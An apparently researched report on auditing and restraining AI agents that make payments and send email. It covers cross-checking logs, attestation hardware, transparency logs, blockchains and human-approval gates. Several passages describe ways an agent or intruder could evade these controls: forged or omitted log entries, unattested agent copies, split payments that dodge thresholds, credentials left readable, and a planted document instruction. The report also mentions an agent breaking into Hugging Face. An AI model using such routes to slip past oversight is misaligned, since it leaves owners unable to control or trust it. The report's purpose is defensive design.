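The building firm's bank already keeps its own record of every payment, which an auditor can compare with the agent's log. A payment on the bank statement with no entry in the log points to an omission, and an entry with no matching payment points to a false record or a failed transfer.

In Zhao's invented example, an agent sends email for a firm. The agent's log contains three external emails with attachments, and all its signatures and hashes are valid. The mail gateway, which other staff run, recorded four. This proves that the log is missing an email sent from the account, but not that the agent sent it, because a person may have used the same account. The bank would likewise be unable to tell the agent from the finance manager if the agent logged in as the manager.

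A bank statement also can't show whether the manager approved a payment. In Zhao's example, a separate server records approvals, and Zhao uses its log to settle a dispute about another email. The firm's policy required approval for that recipient and attachment. The agent's chat window had logged a user's confirmation, but the server had no such approval, so the email broke the policy, whatever the user had intended. Zhao leaves the case of a different email undecided because the server had lost its log for the relevant hour, and a missing log doesn't prove that nobody gave approval.

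This method depends on an outside service that keeps accurate records for long enough and can tell the agent from other users. Many actions involve no such service. An agent that reads payroll files on the firm's own server may leave no trace anywhere else. A commenter in the *Show HN* discussion described a harder case in which a vendor does the agreed work, logs it accurately and also secretly copies the customer's data. The customer has no second record to compare with the vendor's log, because the copying happens entirely on the vendor's systems.

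### False records and the oracle problem

Suppose malicious software takes over the firm's recorder on the day of the false invoice. The software lets the €18,400 payment go through, then records that the manager refused it and no money moved. The recorder hashes this entry like any other, the firm publishes the root, and the false entry passes the insurer's check.

Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem. Oracles supply smart contracts with outside data, such as price feeds, weather reports and sensor readings (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*). A contract that insures a harvest can check the signature on a weather report, but not whether it rained. In an agent ledger, the recorder supplies the outside data. A blockchain can show that the recorder's entry has not changed since publication, but not that the entry is true.

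Under ETHOS, validators would lose a deposit if they approved false data. This could work for rainfall, which many people can measure independently. But only the firm's own systems record whether the manager pressed "refuse", so outside validators would have to rely on the software that may be compromised. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design protects only entries written before an intruder takes full control of the machine, and they accept that nobody can trust later ones.

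The bank statement would expose this lie by showing the money leaving, but it wouldn't reveal that an entry recording the manager's approval was false. Requiring a signature from a key on the manager's own phone would make the approval much harder to forge, unless the intruder also controlled the phone.

Records can also mislead without anyone falsifying them, if software logs more than it has confirmed. If the finance director discovers the fraud and orders all agent payments to stop, the order has to reach both the payment gate and the software that controls the company's cards. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) explains why a log should not just record "stopped" at this point. After someone decides on the order, the system may fail to send it, or the gate may fail to receive it or apply it. Even if the gate reports that it applied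 the order, someone still has to check that payments stopped. The gate's report also doesn't show whether the cards have been stopped.

A missing confirmation is just as ambiguous, because either the order or the reply may have been lost. Abak proposes that the log record only that no confirmation had arrived by a certain time. A payment sent before the gate applied the order would also stay on the record as sent. These rules for evidence are proposals in an individual draft posted with the IETF in September 2026. They would prevent a log from overstating what happened, but Abak notes that neither a signature nor a receipt from a public log proves that the underlying report is true.

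### Hardware that vouches for the software

An operator could also switch off the recorder or replace it with a dishonest version. TRACE, the hardware-backed standard now at the Linux Foundation, makes this harder to hide. Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or change. The chip computes a hash of the software it loads there and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider can then check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published software. If the operator has removed the recorder, the hashes differ.

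The example record in *TRACE v0.1* combines this hash with the model's identity, the policy in force, the sensitivity of the data, the number of tool calls (three) and a hash of the tool-call transcript. It doesn't include the transcript itself, so a reader who wants to know what the agent did needs to get it from the operator. The format supports certain Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware, and its makers released it as a developer preview in June 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026) reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many companies use it.

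Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the software that passes on an agent's tool calls in such an environment, although their prototype doesn't. An outsider would no longer have to take the operator's word that the recorder was running, but would still have to trust the chip maker, its keys and the published code.

The hardware is a weak point too. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that TRACE does not protect against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as a program's timing or memory use. An attacker who obtained a signing key this way could forge records. TRACE supports Intel's TDX technology, and *TDXRay*, a study of TDX by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, reports that most confidential computing deployments leave an important class of side channels out of their threat models. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving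 Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, finds the reasons for using such hardware compelling but acknowledges the usual objections about side channels and trust in manufacturers.

Aaron Fulkerson, who heads OPAQUE, the company that contributed TRACE, made a bolder claim to reporters. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that, with general adoption, "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did." But the proof covers only actions that pass through the attested software. If someone runs another copy of the agent on an ordinary laptop with the same bank login, the attested copy's record will be accurate but will omit payments made from the laptop. The bank could prevent those payments by accepting only requests signed inside the protected environment. Even then, an unmodified agent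 could treat the false invoice as genuine, and TRACE would correctly record that the approved software had requested the payment.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the firm could show the insurer that every payment above €5,000 in the day's log carries a manager's signature, without revealing any suppliers. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave such proofs to future work. They would help with privacy, but they would not cover payments missing from the log.

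A more ambitious proof would show that a particular AI model produced a particular output from a given input. If the model runs on another company's servers, the firm could use the proof to check that the company had not substituted a cheaper model. But producing the proof takes a lot of computation, because it has to account for the billions of calculations that a large model performs for each word or part of a word.

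Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. That model is about the size of the smaller one in ALEETH's test, and leading models are probably far larger. At 15 minutes per proof and only one model run per action, the building firm's 20,000 daily actions would need about 208 proving systems working around the clock. Newer methods are probably faster than this two-year-old result, but they would have to be more than 200 times faster for one system to keep up.

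Even a valid proof would not show whether the invoice was genuine. The insurer would also have to trust the proof method and the software that implements it, and know that the firm had supplied the real input.

### Records that nobody reads

The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took about 17,600 actions over five days, by Kuan's account, and the company could retrieve only some of its logs. Help Net Security calculates that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break to read them all. At that speed, the building firm would need about 42 people, each reading for eight hours, to read one day's log.

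Searchable fields reduce the work of investigating an incident. In their simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues could also use the structured log to trace the harmful action to a malicious instruction planted in a document, which they could not do with a text search of the plain log. But they designed both the attack and the questions, so the result doesn't show how quickly an investigator would understand a real incident.

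Some rules also require judgment that searching the log can't replace. The log can show that an email with a certain attachment went to a journalist, but someone has to read the attachment to decide whether sending it broke a rule against disclosing identifying information.

A record can be public without anyone checking it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators deposit money, which an outsider could claim by proving fraud. This might work when an operator publishes two conflicting histories, because the conflict would prove the fraud. It would do little about an omitted action, because the outsider would have no proof.

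### Evidence, deterrence and prevention

An action record can limit the loss from an action if someone responds to it quickly, but it doesn't stop the action itself. Software that compares the agent's log with the bank's records every hour would reveal an unlogged payment within about an hour, perhaps while the bank could still recall it. A monthly comparison might reveal it weeks later. The blockchain doesn't speed up detection, because the firm can compare the records before it publishes anything.

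A record could also deter people who expect someone to check it and who have something to lose. An employee tempted to approve a friend's invoice might decide not to, and a vendor might behave more carefully if a customer could cancel the contract. Kuan says vendors adopt his software because it helps them win customers, which gives them at least one reason to care about the result. The thief who sent the false invoice has much less to fear from a record that names only the firm and its agent. Neither Zhao nor Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether logging changes anyone's behaviour, so the size of any deterrent effect is unknown.

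The comparison can prevent the loss only if it happens before the action. Zhao recommends that the mail gateway check for a valid approval before it delivers an email. A bank could likewise hold the €18,400 until it received the manager's signed approval for that amount and account.

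## Does the record need a blockchain?

The building firm could delete Tuesday's entries from its log without being detected because nobody outside the firm had a copy of the hashes. A blockchain is one way to give outsiders that copy. The table compares four ways to keep the firm's log. An entry is final when nobody can undo it without others noticing.

| | Who could rewrite entries | Who could block or hide them | Cost | When an entry is final | Who may change the rules |
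|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own signed log | The operator | The operator | Storage and computing | Never, against the operator | The operator |
| A public append-only log with outside monitors | The log's operator, at the risk of exposure | The log's operator | Servers, and people to monitor them | When outsiders hold a hash that covers it | The log's operator |
| A permissioned blockchain | A colluding majority of members, sometimes fewer | The same group | A machine for each member, and agreement among them | When the members have voted | The members |
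| A public blockchain | Whoever controls most of the voting power | The same group; a single machine can only delay an entry | A fee for each entry | After several more blocks, usually minutes | The people who run the machines, if enough of them adopt the change |

With all four, the firm can keep an action out by never submitting it.

Fees are a weak argument against using a public blockchain for hashes, because publishing one a day costs about a cent. At the November prices, storing the full records in an Ethereum contract, at 10 megabytes a day, would cost about $740 a day, and anyone could read them. A permissioned blockchain can avoid fees and limit who reads the records, but each member holds a copy and could leak it.

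### How Certificate Transparency works

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate stating that the site's key belongs to the bank's domain. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and some have issued false ones. *CertLedger* (Kubilay, Kiraz and Mantar, 2018) lists several cases. In July 2011, attackers who had broken into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, obtained 531 fraudulent certificates for domains that included Google's. At least 300,000 internet addresses connected to Google services through them, and 99% of the traffic came from Iran.

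Google introduced Certificate Transparency in 2013. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to one or more public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp and adds the certificate to a Merkle tree. A browser may refuse a certificate that has no valid timestamp. Domain owners, or companies working for them, monitor the logs for certificates the owners never ordered. The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they let the domain owner find out about it.

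A dishonest log operator can still cheat by keeping two trees, which is called a split-world attack. The operator puts the false certificate in the second tree and shows that tree only to the victims. Their browsers receive valid proofs from it, while the monitors receive valid proofs from the clean tree. To detect this, someone has to compare the signed roots that the two groups received. Two different roots for a log of the same length prove that the operator cheated. If the lengths differ, only an honest operator can prove that the longer log begins with the shorter one. As Kubilay and colleagues point out, this works only if enough browsers and servers exchange roots and between them have seen both versions.

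A log of agents' actions would lack some of these advantages. A bank has a strong reason to look for false certificates in its own name and can recognise one immediately. Few outsiders have a similar reason to check the building firm's 20,000 daily actions, and the firm would probably publish only hashes of them. Monitors could then check that nobody had rewritten the log, but not whether the payments in it were proper. The firm's bank would also have to refuse payments that had no receipt from the log, as browsers do with certificates, because the firm could otherwise bypass the log.

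### Who governs a blockchain

*A Decision Framework for Blockchain Adoption* (Capocasale and Perboli, 2022) describes a blockchain as a database that its participants can alter by majority vote. The members of a permissioned blockchain decide who gets a vote. If seven firms have one vote each, any four can rewrite the history, and some voting methods fail with fewer. The other three could take their old copies to court, but the ledger in use would be the four firms' version.

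On a public blockchain, anyone can join and gain voting power, usually by contributing computing work or depositing the chain's currency. Rewriting a large chain would take enormous resources. Small chains are more vulnerable, and Capocasale and Perboli warn that majority attacks are "not uncommon". Whether the rules change depends on whether the people who run the machines install the new software. A firm that only publishes hashes has almost no influence over that decision.

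A system built on a blockchain also needs someone in charge. Kubilay and colleagues propose replacing the certificate logs with CertLedger, which could run on a public blockchain such as Ethereum. A board would still decide which certificate authorities to trust. Its members would sign their decisions jointly, and the design is secure only if no more than a set number of them are corrupt. When the board declared an authority untrusted, a smart contract would revoke every certificate that authority had issued. A blockchain registry of agents would also need people to decide which operators' keys were genuine, and everyone else would have to trust those people even though their decisions were public.

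### Applying Wüst and Gervais's questions

Karl Wüst and Arthur Gervais, computer scientists at ETH Zürich, wrote a widely used set of questions for deciding whether a system needs a blockchain. *A Primer for Blockchain* (2019) quotes their general rule that a blockchain makes sense only when "multiple mutually mistrusting entities" want to change a system's state and will not agree on an online trusted third party. *Do you need a Blockchain* (Gerard, 2018) lists the questions in order and criticises them.

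They give different answers in two cases. In the first, the building firm audits its own agents. In the second, seven rival building firms in different countries use agents to bid for the same loads of timber, and the bids go into a shared record.

| Question | One firm auditing its own agents | Seven rivals bidding across borders |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system need to store data about its current state? | Yes | Yes |
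| Are there several writers? | No, the firm runs all the agents | Yes |
| Can they use a trusted third party that is always online? | Not needed | Possibly not |
| Are all the writers known? | Not needed | Yes, unless anyone may bid |
| Do all the writers trust each other? | Not needed | No |
| Must the public be able to check the record? | Not needed | Only if the firms or the law require it |
| Result | No blockchain | No blockchain if they agree on a third party. Otherwise a permissioned one, or a public one if anyone may bid |

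In the first case, the second question already rules out a blockchain. If each agent counted as a separate writer, the third question would give the same result, because the firm can rely on its own log server. Capocasale and Perboli object to the second question, arguing that a blockchain can be useful with a single writer if several other parties want to keep what it writes and stop it from altering past entries. The firm's insurer and bank might want that, but they can each act as a witness instead, since they don't need to vote on which entries are valid.

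If the firm ran every machine in a blockchain itself, it would gain even less. Capocasale and Perboli see little or no use for such blockchains, except perhaps in marketing. Gerard's example is the World Food Programme, which set up a private version of Ethereum with itself as the only user.

The second case depends mostly on whether the rivals can agree on a third party to keep the record. If they accept a trade association or a bank, an ordinary log would be enough. A simple sale needs even less, because the buyer's agent and the seller's agent can both sign the order and each side can keep a copy. A shared record matters more when the sequence of events decides who gets what. If two agents claim the last load of timber, each firm's log may be accurate and still not settle which bid came first. Firms that won't let any one party decide the sequence have a use for a blockchain.

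Even then, a permissioned blockchain run by the seven bidders might be a poor choice. Capocasale and Perboli describe friends who bet on different horses and let a smart contract hold the stakes. Most of them lose, so most have a reason to vote to take their money back. The timber auctions have the same problem, with one winner and six losers for every load. The firms have a reason to behave because they will meet again at the next auction, but one very large contract might be worth the damage to future dealings. They would be safer with a record kept by non-bidders, such as a public blockchain or an outside log with several witnesses.

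Capocasale and Perboli also ask whether one party is much stronger than the rest. Amazon can make sellers use its database, so it has no reason to share control of it. A supplier that sold most of the region's timber could likewise make the seven firms use its own database.

Gerard's main criticism is that Wüst and Gervais overlook append-only logs that work without a blockchain. Linux developers have kept their source code in one, Git, since 2005. Git links each version to earlier ones by their hashes. Linux has many writers, not all of them known, who shouldn't have to stay connected to a central service, so the questions, taken literally, would prescribe a public blockchain. A reader made the fair point that whoever hosts the code could carry out the split-world attack by sending different versions to different developers, and that Git works because the developers trust their hosts. The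 seven rivals would need witnesses to protect them from this attack, whereas the Linux developers have largely managed without them.

### SCITT

In June 2026, the IETF published a standard that applies the idea behind Certificate Transparency to other kinds of records. The design is called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*). The standard has been through public review and represents the consensus of the IETF community.

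The issuer of a record signs it and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, checks the record against its own registration policy, adds the record to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone who has the service's public key can check the receipt offline. An issuer can submit a hash if the record is too large or too sensitive to send. A service may use a blockchain to protect its log, but the standard doesn't require one.

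The operator of a service can change the policy at any time, but must put each new policy in the log so that an auditor can see which rules applied to each entry. The log itself can also change, because if someone steals the key that signs receipts, the service can roll the log back to a point before the theft. Birkholz and colleagues therefore let an issuer register the same record with several services, and a reader decides which ones to trust.

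The seven timber firms could each choose a service in their own country and register every bid with all the chosen services. This would make it hard for any one operator to hide a bid. It wouldn't settle which of two bids came first, because the services might have received them in different orders. According to the standard, the order in a log may also differ from the order in which issuers signed.

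SCITT has the limits described in the previous section, since an issuer can register a false record or withhold one. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to accept only records that have a receipt from a service they trust. The standard was written with software supply chains in mind, and agents would need their own record format.

### Three drafts, three formats

Several people have proposed such a format in Internet-Drafts. Anyone can post an individual draft, and posting it does not make it an IETF standard. A draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it, and the IETF says it should be cited only as "work in progress". Dembowski's Proof-of-Behavior draft was due to expire on 22 October 2026. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), also known as Acta Signed Receipts, is due to expire on 2 March 2027. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposed the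 Agentic Integrity Verification Standard in March, so it reached its six-month limit in September.

None of the three requires a blockchain. To guard against a key holder who rewrites the chain, Dembowski suggests publishing hashes in an outside append-only log, having a separate service also sign every record, or anchoring the chain on a public blockchain. Stone packs a session's log into a single file that anyone can check without a server or a blockchain.

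The formats are similar but incompatible:

| | Dembowski | Farley | Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the previous record, in the first record | The value "null" | No such field | An empty string |
| Signature | On every record | On every record | One per session, optional |
| What the agent sent to the tool | Hash, optional | Hash, optional | In the record, but not covered by its hash |

The small difference in the first row is enough to make software written for one format reject an honest record in another at the first entry. Farley's draft contains both an older and a newer layout, so a program has to work out which one it has before it can check the signature.

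If the seven timber firms used all three formats, each firm would need three checking programs and rules for translating the fields. The number of drafts is a sign that there is no agreed format yet. SCITT solves part of the problem, because a transparency service can log a record without interpreting its content. The firms could put all three kinds of record in one log, but they would still need to agree on what the records meant.

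The third row of the table points to a more serious fault. The hash covers only the record's number, the session, the type of action, the tool, its cost, the time and the previous hash, although Stone claims that the chain exposes a change to any field. Someone could change the €18,400 in the stored request to €184, and the check would still succeed. The signature wouldn't help, because it covers only those hashes. An optional link between files would reveal the change only if a later file already contained the hash of the original.

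Farley is more careful about what a signature proves. A receipt for the timber payment might state that the supplier's bank had confirmed the new account. The firm signs the receipt, so the firm could have made up the confirmation. An auditor should count the confirmation as independent evidence only if the bank has signed that particular statement. The auditor must also get the bank's key from somewhere other than the receipt and know that the firm doesn't control it.

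### Estonia's state records

Estonia was using linked hashes to protect state records before AI agents were in commercial use. Its system, KSI, comes from the company Guardtime and dates from 2007. According to SiliconANGLE (2016), the government began working with Guardtime in 2011, and in 2016 planned to add KSI to a database of more than a million health records. Estonia first used KSI in production in 2012, in the register of successions (inheritances), according to a PwC report quoted by ForkLog. Guardtime also lists the property, population and business registries and the digital court system among KSI's users.

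KSI combines hashes in a Merkle tree and links successive roots, much as the Flight Recorder does. e-Estonia's *KSI Blockchain* claims that not even the government could alter the data "and get away with it". This could be true only of changes made after registration.

Whether KSI is a blockchain depends on the definition. Gerard argues in *Estonia's smartcard security problem is probably not blockchain-related* that it is closer to a plain Merkle tree because it has no process like Bitcoin's for agreeing on the next block, though he concedes the point is disputable. Semenzin, Rozas and Hassan found in *Blockchain-based application at a governmental level* that people in Estonia held sharply different views inside and outside the country's institutions, with one side picturing a permissioned blockchain and the other a public one.

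KSI links hashes as a blockchain does, but it limits who takes part, and its protection comes from what e-Estonia calls its "widely witnessed" property. It is most like the second option in the first table, a log with outside witnesses. Some accounts also confuse KSI with X-Road, the system Estonian agencies use to exchange data. NIIS's *There is no blockchain technology in X-Road* corrects this mistake.

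Estonia is a useful precedent for protecting official records this way for years without a public blockchain. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because a land registry changes slowly and landowners have a strong interest in checking their own entries. Much of the public information about the system also comes from the government and the vendor, and Gerard complains that e-Estonia's material mixes current uses with future plans.

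### If nobody trusts the auditor either

Advocates of blockchains reply that every alternative relies on some outsider, who may be no more trustworthy than the operator. Kubilay and colleagues apply Wüst and Gervais's questions to certificate logs and reject the trusted third party because a strong adversary can take control of any such party. Certificate authorities were trusted third parties with audits and published policies, yet one of them, DigiNotar, still failed. Wang similarly objects to relying on outside evaluators to watch AI companies.

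The argument is somewhat persuasive for agents. An auditor or a witness service may depend on the operator for business. A government could order a log operator and an auditor in the same country to hide the same entry. The seven timber firms might reasonably refuse to use a log based in a rival's country.

This is a good argument against relying on one outsider, but it doesn't follow that the record needs a blockchain. The firms could give their hashes to witnesses in several countries, including some with opposing interests, such as an insurer and a competitor. All of them would have to collude to hide a change. With a public blockchain, nobody has to recruit these witnesses, persuade a rival to accept them or keep them in business for ten years. That is a good practical reason to publish a hash there, even if the log stays on an ordinary server.

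## How would an agent be held until a person gives permission?

The permission gate, not the ledger, kept the €18,400 in the building firm's account. A gate reliably holds a payment only if the agent has no other way to make it and each permission covers one exact operation.

### From request to release

A complete gate would work in six steps:

1. The agent submits a request that states the operation in full, including the amount, the recipient's account and the invoice.
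2. The gate applies the policy, which classes operations by kind, amount, recipient and how easily someone could reverse them. It then releases, refuses or holds the request.
3. If it holds the request, it gives it a number and an expiry time and sends it to the people who may approve it.
4. An approver reads the request and signs it with a private key that the agent cannot reach.
5. The gate checks the signature, the signer's authority, the expiry time and whether the signed details match the waiting request.
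6. The gate logs the approval, carries out the operation and logs the result.

To tie the approval to this one payment, the manager signs

approval = Sign( H(request, request number, expiry time) )

where H is the hash function and Sign uses the manager's private key. If the agent changes the account number afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the gate refuses. The gate also marks each request number as used, so that one approval can't pay the same invoice twice.

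Lightspark, a payments company, documents a working gate with most of these steps. Its service checks a request again after the customer approves it, because someone may have paused the agent or lowered its limit in the meantime. For some currency transfers, the service sends nothing and asks for approval again if the price has moved against the customer by more than an agreed tolerance.

Lightspark's approval step is weaker than step 4. The customer approves in another company's app, and that company's server passes on the decision using its own credentials. Lightspark warns that it cannot see the customer, and it advises the app to confirm the decision first with a passkey or an emailed code. A thief with the app company's credentials could approve payments that no customer had seen.

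The company also tells developers to present an agent's description of a purchase as the agent's own words, since nobody has verified it. In the false invoice, the claim that the supplier had changed banks was one such description. However clear the screen is, the approver still has to read it.

The order of steps 5 and 6 matters if the software crashes. Dembowski's draft requires the gate to store a refusal before it returns an error to the agent. But the gate stores the record of a permitted action only after the action has run, so a crash in between could leave a payment with no stored record. The draft has no step for human approval, because its gate can only allow or deny.

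### One policy and six requests

Suppose the firm replaces its old policy with three levels. Payments up to €100 go through without approval. Payments above €100 and up to €5,000 need one approval, and larger ones need approval from two of three people: the finance manager, the finance director and the owner.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| €64 for screws, to a known supplier | Passes |
| €1,250 for scaffolding, to a known supplier | One approval |
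| €18,400 for timber, to a new account | Two approvals |
| €95 to a new account | Passes |
| €4,900 as 49 payments of €100 | All 49 pass |
| €18,400 as four payments of €4,600 | One approval for each |

The policy handles the first three requests well, but the other three reveal gaps. The firm can close the first gap by restoring its old rule that any payment to a new account needs approval. This would also stop a thief who splits a payment to a new account, but not a faulty agent that pays a known supplier 49 times.

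The extra rule that catches the 49 payments is a limit on their total. The gate adds up everything it has released without approval in the past 24 hours, and lets a payment of *a* euros through only if

*a* ≤ 100 and *a* + (total released without approval in the past 24 hours) ≤ 300.

The first three payments pass and the fourth waits for a person. A thief who stays within the daily limit could still take €300 a day, or €9,000 in 30 days, so the firm also needs a monthly limit. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, lets users of its agent wallets set limits per payment, day, week and month.

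The gate should total the agent's spending over the 24 hours before each new payment. If the total reset at midnight, an agent could spend €300 at 23:59 and another €300 two minutes later. The gate must also set money aside as soon as it accepts a request. Otherwise, an agent could send ten €100 requests at once, and the gate might check all ten before counting any of them toward the total.

One careless or dishonest approver could authorise the full €18,400 through the four payments of €4,600. To prevent this, the gate could add up payments to the same recipient over seven days, including those that people had approved. The first €4,600 would need one approval, but the second would bring the total to €9,200 and need two. Ordinary invoices from large suppliers would then need a second approver more often. A thief with four accounts could avoid the rule, although each account would be new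 and would need at least one approval.

### What a smart contract can refuse

A smart contract cannot control money in a bank account, so the firm would first have to buy tokens on a blockchain, such as privately issued digital euros, and its suppliers would have to accept them. The contract would then control the tokens, and the machines that run the blockchain would reject any transfer that broke the contract's rules.

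The simplest rule is a spending limit, which Safe's *Set up and use spending limits* describes for its smart-contract accounts. The account's signers choose a spender, which can be an agent, and set an amount and a period. The spender can spend up to that amount without further signatures, but anything larger needs the account's usual number of signatures.

Safe does not restrict where the spender sends the money, so a hijacked agent could send the whole allowance to a thief. The limit applies to total spending in each period, so a €300 allowance permits a single payment of €300. The allowance also resets at the end of each period, so an agent could spend all of it just before the reset and again just after.

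*Allowance exceeded*, from MetaMask, the maker of a widely used crypto wallet, describes contracts that add up past transfers on the blockchain and reject any transfer that would take the total over a limit. The contracts keep a separate total for each grant of permission, so a firm that gives its agent two grants of €300 has authorised €600 in total.

Short-lived keys limit how long an agent can act as well as how much it can spend. The firm gives the agent a key for one job, and the key stops working at a set time. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common format for apps to request such permissions from a wallet. The permission goes to a separate session account, and in one example it lasts an hour. In an example from MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)*, an app may spend 10 USDC a day for a month. A thief who stole either key could use only what remained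 of the allowance before it expired. The ERC-7715 draft leaves enforcement to the wallet, and Isailovic and colleagues acknowledge that users have to trust the wallet's software.

Multi-signature accounts require several keys to sign a transfer. In Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions*, the simplest recommended account has three keys, any two of which can move money. The agent holds one key and two people hold one each. The agent therefore needs one person's signature, while the two people can act without the agent. The guide says an attacker can't compromise the account by tricking the agent into making a malicious transaction, but this is true only if neither person signs it.

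The firm's largest payments need two people, so it would use an account with four keys, one for the agent and three for the approvers, and require three signatures. For the middle level it could open a second account with the same four keys, require two signatures and never keep more than €5,000 there. Refilling that account from the main one would need two people. This limit would also stop the four payments of €4,600 after the first, because at most €400 would remain.

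Two of three is a useful compromise between safety and delay. Suppose each approver has a 90% chance of being available before a request expires, and a thief has a 1% chance of having copied any particular approver's key. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Approvals needed | Enough people are available | Thief has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| One particular person | 90% | 1% |
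| Any one of three | 99.9% | 2.97% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Letting any one of the three approve alone nearly triples the risk of theft compared with relying on one person. In a real firm the chances are not fully independent, since all three may be away in August and one convincing email may fool them all.

### Where the gate must hold the password

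A smart contract cannot stop an email, a database deletion, a server command or an ordinary bank transfer, because the systems that carry out these actions don't check a blockchain first. For these actions, the gate has to sit between the agent and the tool and hold the credential that the tool requires.

| Operation | What the agent can do alone | What only the gate has |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Write a draft | The mail account's password |
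| Delete database records | Read them, with a read-only login | A login that can delete |
| Run a command on a live server | Try it on an isolated copy | The server's access key |
| Pay by bank transfer | Prepare the payment | The login that can release it |

The agent can bypass the gate if a copy of the mail password is in a file it can read. Dembowski recommends building the gate outside the agent's process for a similar reason. An agent that can set up the recording software could do so without a policy.

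The firm could record each approval on a blockchain and have the gate look for it there. The record might help an auditor later, but only the gate would stop the email, and it could just as well check a signature sent straight from the manager's phone.

Ledger, a French maker of hardware wallets, suggests a simpler method that needs no separate gate. A person signs in to an online service with a physical device, and the agent then works within that session. The sign-in proves a person was present at the start, but it permits everything the agent does until the session ends.

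Reversibility matters more for these operations than for small payments. One approval may be enough for an agent to delete records that are in last night's backup, but deleting the backup itself should need two. Nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it, so the firm might hold any email that sends an attachment to a new contact.

### The hold in *Right to History*

In *Right to History*, the operator gives an agent a temporary grant with a budget and a list of permitted actions, and marks some of those actions as needing a person's approval. When the agent submits a marked action, the software logs the request, sets aside part of the budget and waits for a decision. The agent can continue with other work in the meantime. If a person approves, the software checks the agent's permissions again before it logs the action.

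The budget consists of points, which limit how much an agent can do. Changing a file uses 15 points. A refused request uses 20% of the points the action would have used, which is 3 points for a file change. This deduction is meant to discourage agents from testing the boundaries with endless requests. An agent with 1,000 points that did nothing else could still make 329 refused requests to change a file before the software stopped it, which seems too many for the person who has to answer them.

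In eight trials, the software took about 3 milliseconds to hold and then release an action, not counting the time a person would need to decide. Almost all of any delay would therefore come from waiting for the person's decision.

A more serious limitation is that the hold delays only the record of a command, not the command itself. An agent's report must include the command's exit code and a hash of its output, and neither exists until the command has run. The paper leaves confining the agent to whoever builds it. To prevent commands from running without approval, the builder would have to keep the credentials away from the agent and release them, or run the command, only after a person approves.

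### What current wallets do

Romandini and colleagues point out that blockchain operations often require access to a user's private keys, and that an agent with those keys becomes a target for attackers. This is a practical reason to keep a wallet's keys separate from the agent that uses it. The companies below all say they have ways to avoid or limit this risk, and the descriptions here come from the companies themselves.

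| Wallet | What goes ahead without a person | When a person decides | What enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Transfers within the spending limit | Any larger transfer | A smart contract |
| MetaMask, Guard Mode | Transactions within the policy that pass a security scan | Anything else, by phone or email | MetaMask's service |
| WaaP, from human.tech | Requests within set limits | Anything beyond them, by Telegram, email or push notification | Software that checks before signing |
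| Ledger | Reading balances and drafting transactions | Every transaction | A hardware device that holds the key |

The last column shows that a wallet can move money on a blockchain without using the blockchain to enforce its policy. human.tech's *Proof of Personhood and Agent Wallets Explained* (2026) claims that the limits on the company's wallet are "enforced by math, not by terms of service". The wallet splits the key between the user and a secure enclave, so the agent never has the whole key. But the wallet's policy software approves or rejects each payment before anything is signed, and the company notes that a blockchain cannot identify who or what is behind a signature. If the software wrongly approved a payment, the blockchain would accept it. A limit in a smart contract would still apply if the wallet company's server failed or an intruder took it over.

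Ledger gives people the most control. SiliconANGLE's *Ledger launches Agent Stack to keep AI agents away from crypto keys* (2026) reported the launch of Agent Stack in July. An agent might find a flight to Lisbon for under $300 and draft the payment, and the user would then confirm the exact charge on the Ledger device. Ledger says these tools are in early development.

Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, takes almost the opposite approach and lets an agent spend within set limits without asking each time. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* quotes a complaint that agents are "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point". According to Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, the user limits the amount per session and per transaction, and the private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure. This works well for the building firm's €64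 payment for screws, but not for the €18,400 transfer, unless the firm sets a limit low enough to block it.

MetaMask sells both approaches in one product. Its Beast Mode removes the lists of approved recipients and the 24-hour limit but keeps the security scan. CryptoSlate's *MetaMask just gave AI agents a DeFi wallet with a leash* points out that even the stricter mode depends on the user's choices, because the user may set a limit too high for the task or approve a service that contains a risky contract.

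### Who may change the policy

The operator normally writes the policy and can write an ineffective one. If the firm set its first limit at €5 million, the gate would enforce the policy correctly but stop almost nothing. An insurer could require a particular policy as a condition of cover, keep a copy, and compare its hash with the policy hash that Dembowski's proposal includes in every record.

A policy change needs at least as much protection as the operations it affects. Otherwise, the finance manager could raise the one-approval limit from €5,000 to €20,000 and then approve the €18,400 payment alone. The firm should require two of its three approvers to agree to any change that loosens the policy.

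Tightening an agent's limits can be easier than loosening them. MetaMask requires the user's approval for a switch to Beast Mode but applies a switch back to Guard Mode at once. Safe requires every change, including a tighter limit, to be signed and executed. If a firm discovered a fraud, its agent could keep spending up to the old limit until both steps were complete.

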